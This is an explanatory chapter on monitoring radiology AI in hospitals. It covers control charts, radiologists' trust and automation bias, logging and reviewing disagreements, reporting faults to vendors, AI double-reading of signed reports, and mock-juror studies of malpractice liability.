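An imaging program can stop receiving scans, a failure unrelated to its accuracy. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that it developed itself, mostly for measuring or processing scans. Weekly counts of processed scans were enough to reveal that two of the programs had dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the program.

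A control chart plots such a count against the range expected by chance. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and its software normally flags 7% of them, or 35. If the limits are set three standard deviations from the average, as is common, any count from 18 to 52 falls within them. A doubling to 70 would stand out at once, but a rise to 45 could last for months with the typical weekly count still inside the limits.

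A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from every patient:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log of the likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable each result would be if the odds of a flag had doubled, for example, with how probable it would be if nothing had changed. If 7% of women are normally flagged, each flagged woman adds 0.63 to the total and each unflagged woman subtracts 0.07. The total usually stays near zero, but if the odds double, it reaches an alarm limit of 5 after about 220 women. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a change.

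Luis and colleagues tested charts of this kind with two chest X-ray products at a British hospital trust, using 898 past X-rays. They adjusted the expected rate of each finding for the patient's age and sex, and looked for a doubling or halving of its odds. The rates of most findings were stable. One product began to report cloudy areas in the upper lungs more often and two types of change in the aorta less often, and the other began to report masses in the centre of the chest more often.

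Some of these alarms may be due to chance. Luis and colleagues set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a department with 40 charts should expect about two false alarms even if nothing changes. They couldn't analyse the same data from a second trust, because the system had kept the raw data for only 30 days.

Charts like these monitor how often the software flags something, not how often it is right. Accuracy takes much longer to check. If the share of correct lone flags fell from 2% to 1%, a CUSUM chart with the same limit would need about 1,600 lone flags to detect the drop. At the rate in the screening example, the department would have to screen about 24,000 women to get that many flags, and it would also have to wait for their outcomes.

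Kelly and colleagues therefore used the flag rate as an early substitute. They aimed to keep the software's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. Even this was hard to judge, because the mix of women varied greatly from week to week, and the two services found only 73 cancers in the whole trial period.

The rate of disagreement is another early signal. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts or sequential tests to monitor how often clinicians disagree with an AI that grades other medical software. An alarm might mean the AI has changed, but a change in the mix of patients or elsewhere in the clinic could also trigger it. The paper therefore recommends a review before anyone switches off a tool that may be preventing harm.

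Comparing how often different radiologists disagree with the AI can narrow down the cause. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist quoted in Carey (2026, *ECR*), says that if every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, the AI probably has a problem. If only one does, the problem may lie with that radiologist. That radiologist could still be right, so the department also needs to check how those cases turned out.

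### How much trust each kind of evidence supports

A department can have some evidence about AI software before using it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends testing the software on representative local cases first, then monitoring it in use. Randomised trials can show whether a way of working with AI benefits patients, but their results may not apply to a department that works differently. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a Danish programme where recalls fell by 20% with AI and a Spanish one where they rose by 13%. It attributes such differences to thresholds and how programmes handle disagreements rather than to the algorithm.

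| Evidence | What it can show | What can mislead | How much trust it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor validation | Whether the software can tell diseased from healthy patients on a chosen set of images | The set may have far more disease than normal practice, or come from other scanners | Enough to justify a local test |
| Local retrospective test | Sensitivity, false alarms and shared misses among the department's own past patients | Radiologists' past decisions affect which cancers were found, and scanners may have changed | Enough to choose a threshold and a starting estimate for lone flags |
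| Logged disagreements without follow-up | How often radiologists reject the AI's output | Radiologists may be wrong to reject it | None on who is right, but a sudden change is a reason to investigate |
| Logged disagreements with follow-up | How often each is right when they disagree, by finding and score | Small groups, untraced patients and new software versions | Enough to decide which kinds of lone flag to act on in that department |
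| Randomised trial | Whether screening or diagnosis works better with AI than without it | The result depends on the threshold, the readers and how they settle disagreements | Enough to adopt a similar way of working, but not to settle a particular disagreement |

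## How radiologists' trust in AI changes in practice

A department that follows up disagreements between its radiologists and its AI can calculate how far to trust the AI. Radiologists without such a record still form an opinion of the AI as they use it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked for five years how often radiologists at a large American hospital system accepted an AI's findings.

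### Five years of flags for lung clots

The data cover 117,063 CT scans ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism between 2012 and 2024, and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. The system's eight sites began using the same AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The researchers had the software's results for 53,880 scans, so their findings about trust come from fewer than half of the total.

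On average, radiologists rejected 15.9% of the software's flags but only 2.8% of its normal readings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept normal readings more readily, but a low base rate can produce such a gap without any difference in trust. In the earlier embolism example, a radiologist who never saw the AI's output would disagree with 31% of its flags and 5% of its normal readings. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common at these hospitals (1.7% and 1.6% of all scans).

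Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its normal readings throughout.

At the 95th percentile of radiologists, the rejection rate for the AI's flags fell from about 65% at the start to 30% in year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much to the AI for a while and then become more independent.

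Chance could explain much of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and so saw about seven flags a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags and had the same 30% chance of rejecting each one, the 95th percentile would be four rejections out of seven, or 57%. With a 12% chance, the 95th percentile would be two out of seven, or 29%. Both figures are close to the observed ones. The later rise to 50% is harder to explain this way, unless many radiologists saw only a few flags in those years. A department that compares its own radiologists should adjust rejection rates based on few flags towards the average, as in the earlier example of the new scanner.

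Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0% (p = 0.037), while experience made no clear difference. The researchers made several comparisons, so one difference of this size could be due to chance.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. Acceptance was 91% among radiologists who looked at about a quarter of alerts, and 81% both among those who looked at 8% and among those who looked at 45%. The researchers think those who looked least may have ignored the software, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject some alerts.

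### Measuring calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is easier to judge from how often a radiologist follows the AI when it is right and how often they resist it when it is wrong. A rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected flags were wrong.

Suppose the software raises 1,000 flags a year, 900 of them correct. Radiologists reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the second, much as they did at these hospitals. The table shows two ways this could happen.

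| | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, with automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected (of 900) | 210 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong flags rejected (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| All flags rejected | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Follows the AI when it is right | 77% | 97% | 89% |
| Resists the AI when it is wrong | 90% | 90% | 20% |

A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out automation bias. Radiologists who learn when to trust the AI stop rejecting its correct flags and continue to catch the incorrect ones. Radiologists with automation bias give the AI's output too much weight and accept most flags, whether correct or not. Their total errors still fall, from 220 to 180, because most flags are correct and accepting nearly all of them avoids many of the mistakes they made in the first year.

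The sum of the two rates measures how well a radiologist distinguishes correct flags from wrong ones. Someone who follows a random 70% of flags will follow 70% of the correct ones and resist 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 100%. In the table, the total is 167% in the first year, 187% after learning and 109% with automation bias.

A low rate of following the AI isn't always a fault. In the breast screening example, a radiologist with a 2% recall threshold and no other evidence should dismiss every flag that only the AI raised, and so never follows a correct one. If the radiologist instead checks earlier mammograms and recalls only the women whose marked spot is new or growing, both rates are 80%. So the low recall rate for AI-only flags in the Stockholm trial doesn't by itself show that radiologists there trusted the software too little.

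### Why the hospitals' radiologists accepted more flags

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall in rejections is consistent with both learning and automation bias. They also mention incentives, since a hospital may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

The 18-point fall in rejections may not be due to radiologists learning or deferring. If the software kept flagging about 10.7% of scans, either one would have added about 19 diagnosed emboli per 1,000 scans. But radiologists diagnosed emboli in 10.1% of scans before the software was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and the monthly rate showed no discernible change during or after the rollout.

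A change in patients may have hidden the rise, because emergency departments supplied 75% of scans in the AI period, up from 56%. The software may also have raised fewer false flags in later years, in which case radiologists would have rejected fewer without changing how they judged them. The group of radiologists also changed, as five of the sites joined between July 2020 and July 2022, and the average radiologist was active for only 1.7 years of the AI period.

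Death rates don't settle the question either. The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, although the researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. With so many patients, a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the rise isn't good evidence that the software did harm.

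### What the second scans show

The study also examined repeat scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, only 1,375 (3.8%) had a second scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan in 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the software and the radiologist both found an embolism in 8 of the 26, and neither did in 17. In the remaining patient, only the radiologist found one.

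The repeat scans are not enough to conclude that the software had been right about 8 or 9 of the 26, because a new clot could have formed between the scans, or an earlier one could have cleared. Doctors also had some reason to scan these patients again, so these patients may differ from those who never came back.

The percentages imply that another 48 patients had a first scan on which only the radiologist had found an embolism. For 26 of them (54%), neither the radiologist nor the software found one on the second scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists had been unsure about some of these diagnoses. But patients diagnosed with an embolism usually get blood thinners, and clots can dissolve during treatment. When both the radiologist and the software had found an embolism on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of patients who returned. If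 a clear second scan meant that the first diagnosis was wrong, many of the diagnoses both agreed on would have been wrong too.

Independent experts could better distinguish learning from automation bias by re-reading the original scans without seeing the radiologist's or the AI's verdict. If they re-read 300 flagged scans from each year and 10% of the flags were wrong, each sample would contain about 30 wrong flags. At the rates in the table, radiologists in the second year would have rejected about 27 of those 30 if they had learned and about 6 if they had automation bias. The experts might make some of the same mistakes as the radiologists, but they would be unlikely to miss a difference that large.

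The hospitals would also need each radiologist's verdict from before the alert, to know when the software changed it. The system could ask for a provisional verdict before showing the alert. This should be possible because the typical radiologist had already opened the scan when nearly all of their alerts arrived. To test the effect of incentives, a hospital could compare periods when the AI's result stayed in the patient's record with periods when it did not.

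### Too little weight on the AI

Agarwal and colleagues could observe how AI changed individual judgments because some radiologists read the same chest X-ray with and without the AI's estimate. Each of the 227 participants took part in one of three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, and what they saw with it varied from patient to patient: the AI's estimate, the clinical history, both, or neither. Another 33 read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

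The participants had some reason to trust the AI. Before they started, they saw how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research and looked at its output for 50 example X-rays. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. But radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own (0.26 compared with 0.88), a pattern Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

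Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's output is eight times as likely if the finding is present, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The odds should rise to 2, or a probability of 67%. With the weights from the experiment, they become

0.25^0.88 × 8^0.26 = 0.51

which is a probability of 34%. The radiologist moves in the right direction but covers less than a third of the distance.

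If radiologists only gave the AI too little weight, they would lose some of its help, but their judgment would not get worse. The harm comes from treating the AI's reading as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how someone making that mistake would update, then measured how seeing the AI's estimate changed the radiologists' answers.

| Update by someone who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI's estimate |
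|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer to the specialists' verdict |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, these effects almost cancel out, which is why the AI made no difference on average. It helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure but worsened the performance of those who were confident that the finding was absent.

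Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. For cloudy areas in the lung, they calculate that radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without the AI, if missing a finding is very harmful. These conclusions assume that radiologists will continue to combine the AI's estimate with their own evidence badly. If they combined the two correctly, far more cases would be best read by a radiologist with the AI's help. The calculation also treats the opinion of five specialists as the truth, so it is weak support for letting software read any X-ray alone.

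Automation neglect in this experiment is compatible with the high acceptance of the hospital software's flags for lung clots. A radiologist who gave that software no weight would still agree with it about every obvious clot. The software also marks a place that the radiologist can check, whereas the participants in the experiment saw only probabilities.

### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists who give AI too little weight on average can still make mistakes by following it. In an earlier experiment, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the researchers presented invented results as an AI's output and made 12 of them wrong on purpose.

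For four of the cancers, the supposed AI called the X-ray normal. Without AI, the radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong advice, they missed them 33.0% of the time if they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 26.7% if they believed the researchers would delete it. For eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT 51.4% of the time without AI, 86.0% if they believed the result would stay on file, and 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted.

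The radiologists may have been reluctant to leave a disagreement on record, perhaps partly because of how a jury might see it. But the difference between keeping and deleting the result was statistically significant only for false alarms. The figures for missed cancers come from 20 readings per session, with five people each reading four X-rays.

In one session, the AI also drew a box around anything it called suspicious. The radiologists missed the four cancers 20.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The AI had called those X-rays normal, so no box pointed to these cancers. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays left the radiologists with more attention for the X-rays without boxes. This session always came last, however, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

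A larger experiment from 2024 compared two ways of explaining the AI's advice, either highlighting the suspicious area or showing similar images from earlier patients. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI.

| | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
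| Highlighted area | 92.8% of diagnoses correct | 23.6% of diagnoses correct |
| Similar past images | 85.3% of diagnoses correct | 26.1% of diagnoses correct |

These percentages come close to the two rates for calibrated trust, but they measure whether the diagnosis was right rather than whether the physician followed the AI. A physician can reject wrong advice and choose a different wrong diagnosis. The physicians also had AI advice on every X-ray, so the figures don't show how many would have been right without it.

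Compared with showing similar images, highlighting raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, highlighting gives higher overall accuracy if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, physicians would reach the correct diagnosis in 86% of cases with highlighting and 79% with similar images. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told RSNA that participants tended to trust highlighted advice more quickly whether or not it was accurate. A department that chooses highlighting for its higher overall accuracy therefore still needs a safeguard against the AI's errors, such as having radiologists record their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

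### Learning from outcomes

Radiologists at the hospitals with the clot software had little chance to learn from outcomes. Judging by the figures for second scans, only about 1 in 20 patients with a rejected flag had another scan within a month. The median radiologist saw about seven flags a year, so if 10% of flags were wrong, they would see a wrong one less than once a year. They could learn that the software is usually right, but could hardly learn which flags to reject. Their trust would then grow in a way that leads to automation bias, even though each increase was a reasonable response to a correct flag.

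Pooling feedback across the department would give radiologists many more wrong flags to learn from. The feedback should include the radiologists' own results as well as the software's. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits, but they cite Martin (2026), who found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

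Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make some judgments worse. In the earlier example, the radiologist puts the probability at 70%, the AI puts it at 30%, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the two readings and uses the weights from the experiment raises it to 73%. If that radiologist learns to give both readings full weight but still ignores the overlap, the estimate rises to 85%. Useful feedback would therefore show how often the AI is right when the radiologist already holds a particular opinion, which a general accuracy figure leaves out.

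Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research whether training or longer experience would correct these errors. A department could run a small test with old scans whose outcomes it knows. Half of the radiologists would learn the outcome after each reading and half would not, and both groups would then read a new set that included some wrong flags. Suppose the feedback group followed 90% of correct flags instead of 80%, but resisted only 50% of wrong ones instead of 60%. Acceptance would have risen by 10 percentage points for both correct and wrong flags, so the radiologists would have become more willing to accept flags without getting any better at telling which were right.

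## Reviewing disagreements in a department, and the legal risk

Radiologists can learn from outcomes only if somebody collects them, and most of that work has to fit into an ordinary working day. A department therefore needs a routine for reviewing disagreements that starts before the radiologist sees the AI's output and may end years later with a biopsy. The routine also creates a written record of every time a radiologist overruled the software, and some radiologists fear that a patient's lawyer will read it.

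### Logging the disagreement

The radiologist first reads the scan without the AI and enters a provisional verdict, which the system saves with a timestamp. The system then shows the AI's marks. If they conflict with the verdict, the radiologist looks at the marked spot again, compares it with any earlier images and makes a final decision.

A reject button doesn't record why the radiologist rejected the AI's output. A menu of four reasons would cover most cases: the radiologist saw nothing at the mark, saw something and judged it harmless, found it unchanged since an earlier image, or recognised a scar or clip from past surgery. In the invented case, the radiologist would choose "saw nothing". If each entry takes ten seconds, the 673 AI-only flags in the screening example add less than two hours of work per 10,000 women.

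The radiologists' reasons for dismissing flags become useful once the outcomes are known. In an earlier example, radiologists dismissed 475 AI-only flags, and 5 of those flags turned out to mark cancers. Suppose the radiologists dismissed 150 of the 475 because the spot had not changed, and 4 of the 5 cancers were among those 150. The miss rate would then be 2.7% for unchanged spots and 0.3% for the rest. Five cancers are too few to prove that "unchanged" is a bad reason, but it takes little effort to ask radiologists to also check an older mammogram before dismissing a mark as unchanged.

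Some disagreements can't wait for a review. A screening mammogram can go to another reader the next day, but a doctor treating a stroke may be about to give a clot-dissolving drug, which would worsen a bleed in the brain. If the AI marks a bleed on that patient's scan and the radiologist sees none, a second radiologist should look before the patient gets the drug. The department should agree in advance on a list of such findings and on whom to call at night. A clot in the lung and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) would be on most lists.

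### Checking what radiologists reject

Speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology (ECR) discussed what should happen after a radiologist rejects an AI finding. According to Carey, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project that would let radiologists reject a finding from within PACS, the system that stores and displays a hospital's images. He stressed that somebody must then check the rejected findings. Hugh Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. He said that many are harmless but that departments need to collect them all.

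A department that reports 50,000 scans a year would have up to 5,000 discrepancies at that rate, too many to examine closely. It could check every urgent one and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should not be the radiologist who rejected the finding, and should sometimes read the scan without knowing what anyone else concluded, as in the blinded re-readings described earlier.

A log makes it easier to apply Harvey's rule for telling whether a problem lies with the AI or with one radiologist. If ten radiologists all reject most of the marks on images from one scanner but not from the others, the software probably handles that scanner's images badly. If one radiologist rejects twice as many marks as each of the other nine, the logged reasons and outcomes can show whether that radiologist is careless or has learned to recognise a common false alarm.

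The rule can mislead when several radiologists miss the same finding. In the study of children with brittle bones by Pauling and colleagues, the software marked a broken thigh bone that five of the seven radiologists had missed, so a department that relied on the rule alone would have wrongly attributed the error to the software.

### The learning meeting

Once the outcome is known from a biopsy, repeat scan or cancer registry, the department can discuss the case. Under older review schemes such as the American College of Radiology's RADPEER, radiologists score the accuracy of a colleague's earlier report. The college now also accepts peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them without scoring anyone. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends similar sessions, which it calls radiology events and learning meetings.

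When reviewing a disagreement with AI, the chair can show the old scan first, then the software's mark, then the outcome, so that people have to commit to a judgment before hindsight affects what they see. The chair should also include marks that radiologists rightly dismissed and leave out the name of the radiologist who read the scan.

If one radiologist appears from the log to have a recurring problem, the head of department should raise it privately, because radiologists will stop submitting cases if the learning meeting is also used for discipline. The meeting should concentrate on changes that would help everyone, such as automatically displaying the earlier mammogram whenever the software marks something.

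### Reporting faults to the vendor

A false alarm isn't necessarily a fault, since the vendor's own figures predict many. A fault is something those figures don't predict, such as a sudden rise in flags after an update, marks on the wrong breast, or a low score for an obvious mass. A useful fault report includes the image, the software's output, version and threshold, and what the department thinks went wrong.

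Harvey told the ECR audience that busy radiologists are unlikely to search through documentation for an email address to report a single case. He considers this inadequate for high-risk devices and wants vendors to let radiologists report cases from within their normal workflow. He also warned that published safety data make radiology AI look "incredibly safe" because so few people publish such reports.

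The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if it involved a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which a single hospital is unlikely to notice.

US hospitals also have reporting duties under the FDA's medical device reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803). A hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. If the device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within the same time. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report to the FDA.

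Neither the EU regulation nor the US rule requires hospitals to measure how often their software is right. The deadlines start only when someone learns that a device may have caused harm. Nobody is likely to suspect the software when both it and the radiologist missed a cancer.

Once it applies to medical devices, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the supplier's instructions, report risks to the supplier, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for screening. In the invented case, the cancer appeared after 14 months, and a department that had deleted the log after six months could no longer show where the mark was.

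### Deciding in advance what would change

Morozov recommended a governance committee with the power to monitor the software, deal with the vendor and stop using a product. The committee should decide which results would lead to which changes before it sees any results. Otherwise, it is likely to base its decisions on the latest dramatic case. The table gives three invented examples.

| What the department finds | What it has agreed to do |
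|---|---|
| No cancers after full follow-up of 200 AI-only flags with low scores | Raise the threshold so that such flags no longer appear |
| Blinded colleagues would have recalled more than 1 in 20 women whose flags one radiologist dismissed | Send every AI-only flag to a second reader |
| The vendor changes the software without notice or ignores a fault report for 30 days | Suspend the software and use the exit clause in the contract |

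The 200 flags in the first example are enough because, with no cancers among them, the true cancer rate is probably below 1.5%, which is under the 2% recall threshold used earlier. To make the other changes possible, the contract should require notice of updates, give the department access to the scores and keep the original output available until follow-up ends.

### Re-reading signed reports with AI

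A department can also run AI on scans that radiologists have already reported. One program analyses the image, another extracts the findings from the written report, and the system lists the scans where the image seems to show something the report doesn't mention.

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested such a product on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. It listed 5,289 (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for the vendor, Oxipit, reviewed them all in under five hours, about three seconds each, and picked out 47 with a missed finding that could affect the patient's care. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47, which is about 1 in 150 of the listed X-rays and 1 in 720 of the total. The confirmed findings were 25 nodules or masses, 6 small pneumothoraces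 and 4 consolidations (areas where fluid or other material has filled the lung).

Many of the false leads came from how radiologists write. In a sample of the reports, 17.8% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", so the system treated details as missing when the radiologist had probably seen them. The vendor's radiologist also had no access to earlier images. The hospitals rejected 12 of the 47 findings, of which 3 were old abnormalities that had not changed, 7 were not clearly there, and 2 did not matter clinically.

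The review was quick, taking the vendor less than nine minutes for each confirmed finding. But nobody rechecked the other 5,242 listed X-rays, and a radiologist can easily miss a faint nodule in three seconds. Even if the hospitals had carefully re-read a random 500 of them and found nothing, the full set could still have contained about 30 more missed findings, nearly as many as the 35 confirmed. Topff and colleagues also had no data on what happened to the patients, so "confirmed" means that another radiologist agreed, not that later tests proved the finding real.

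*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* used a more selective system at one NHS trust. The system flagged only 330 possible misses in about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans. Two senior radiologists reviewed each flag independently, without knowing who the patient was or who had written the report, and a third settled any differences. They confirmed 63 of the 330 flags (19.1%), of which 61 came from the 261 CT flags and 2 from the 69 X-ray flags. The 61 misses on CT were 29 cases of emphysema, 16 widened aortas, 10 lung nodules and 6 clots.

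The senior radiologists knew that the software had flagged every case, which may have made them more inclined to see a finding. The program that read the reports caused 65 of the 109 nodule flags, often because it didn't recognise "lesion" or another word a radiologist had used.

The paper concludes that the trust's radiologists missed far fewer findings than the 3% to 5% that earlier estimates suggest. The design can't show this because the image software, at the settings used, was expected to detect only 50% to 65% of abnormalities. It would have overlooked many of the radiologists' misses, and more still if it tended to miss the same things they did. IBM Watson Health Imaging, whose software was being tested, sponsored the study.

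A department can shorten the list further by searching for only one important finding. Topff and colleagues describe an American system that looked for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm on emergency CT scans. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists corrected the reports for 34 of them.

Newer models that draft whole reports may find much more, but the evidence so far comes from a company that sells them. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* described an internal study of 237,905 scans that radiologists had read without AI. Radiologists reviewed a random subset without knowing whether each finding came from the model or the original report. The company says the models would have increased the number of lung nodules and masses detected on chest X-rays by 57.5%. In the Dutch study, the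 confirmed nodules added only 2.6% at the general hospital and 1.5% at the cancer centre. Definitions could explain some of this gap, since Topff and colleagues counted only misses that could harm the patient, but a difference this large needs an independent test.

### Before or after the report

Running the AI after the report keeps the radiologist's reading independent, so wrong advice can't influence it as it did in the experiment with invented AI results. It also means fewer interruptions for the radiologist. In the Dutch study, the software had nothing to add to the report on 78.9% of X-rays, so showing its output during the reading would mostly have wasted time. The signed report is also a complete first reading, so the department gets a clean record of disagreements without asking radiologists to enter a provisional verdict.

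The main drawback is delay, because a patient with a missed pneumothorax may have gone home by the time somebody spots it. A department could run the check within minutes for urgent findings and once a week for nodules.

Re-reading also catches only some kinds of mistake. The systems in these studies looked for findings that the report omitted, so they would not flag a reported disease that wasn't there, or a nodule that the radiologist had described but wrongly called benign. Showing the software's output during the reading can help with both.

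In the invented case, the mammogram would have gone on the list because the report said it was normal. That might not have helped the woman, because the reviewer could have dismissed the mark as quickly as the first radiologist did.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere tested whether an AI's correct flag makes a radiologist look more at fault. In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist. In one version, the radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain (652 participants), and in the other a cancer in the chest (682). Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

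| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its normal readings are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The AI's correct flag lowered support for the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags are wrong eliminated this drop in the bleed case. In the cancer case, it changed support by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist once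 they learn that AI makes mistakes.

The penalty is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who receives a flag should look harder, and the AI finding the bleed is some evidence that it was visible. By the same reasoning, the radiologist should get a lot of credit when the AI misses it too. Suppose half of all missed bleeds are obvious, and the AI detects 95% of obvious ones and 60% of subtle ones. If the AI found the bleed, the chance that it was obvious rises from 50% to 61%. If the AI missed it, the chance falls to 11%. The participants instead held the AI's success heavily against the radiologist, while its failure made no clear difference unless they also learned how rarely its normal readings are wrong.

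The relevant error rate in screening is much higher than the experiment's 50%. In the earlier example, about 98% of the AI-only flags were false alarms. That rate might persuade jurors more than 50% did, but a department can give a court such a figure only if it has followed up the flags it dismissed.

### Reading twice

The same group then tested whether the order of reading matters. Another 282 people read about the brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Some were told that the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. The others were told that the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026.

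AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought a radiologist who read the images once had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for a radiologist who read them twice. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading twice seems to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the software.

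A radiologist who records a verdict before seeing the AI's output already reads the scan twice whenever the two disagree. This habit gives a department its best data and may also protect its radiologists, but only if they can prove they read the scan twice. The participants were told about both readings, whereas a real jury would need a timestamped record of them.

Reading every scan twice also takes longer, and the study didn't test what happens when the AI misses the bleed too. Jurors might then see no value in the second reading.

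Countries without juries may not be very different. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German doctors and members of the public in the United States (1,202) and Germany (1,358) to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. When it recommended the standard dose, the German doctors rated following the advice 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 5.31. The American public gave ratings of 5.45 and 4.74. When it recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable.

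The chemotherapy result can't be applied directly to mammograms. A doctor who rejected the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice, but a radiologist who dismisses one of hundreds of flags raised only by the AI is usually following normal practice.

### What courts have decided

Participants in these experiments read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan and argue with one another. Seeing the scan may hurt the radiologist's case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who warned that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

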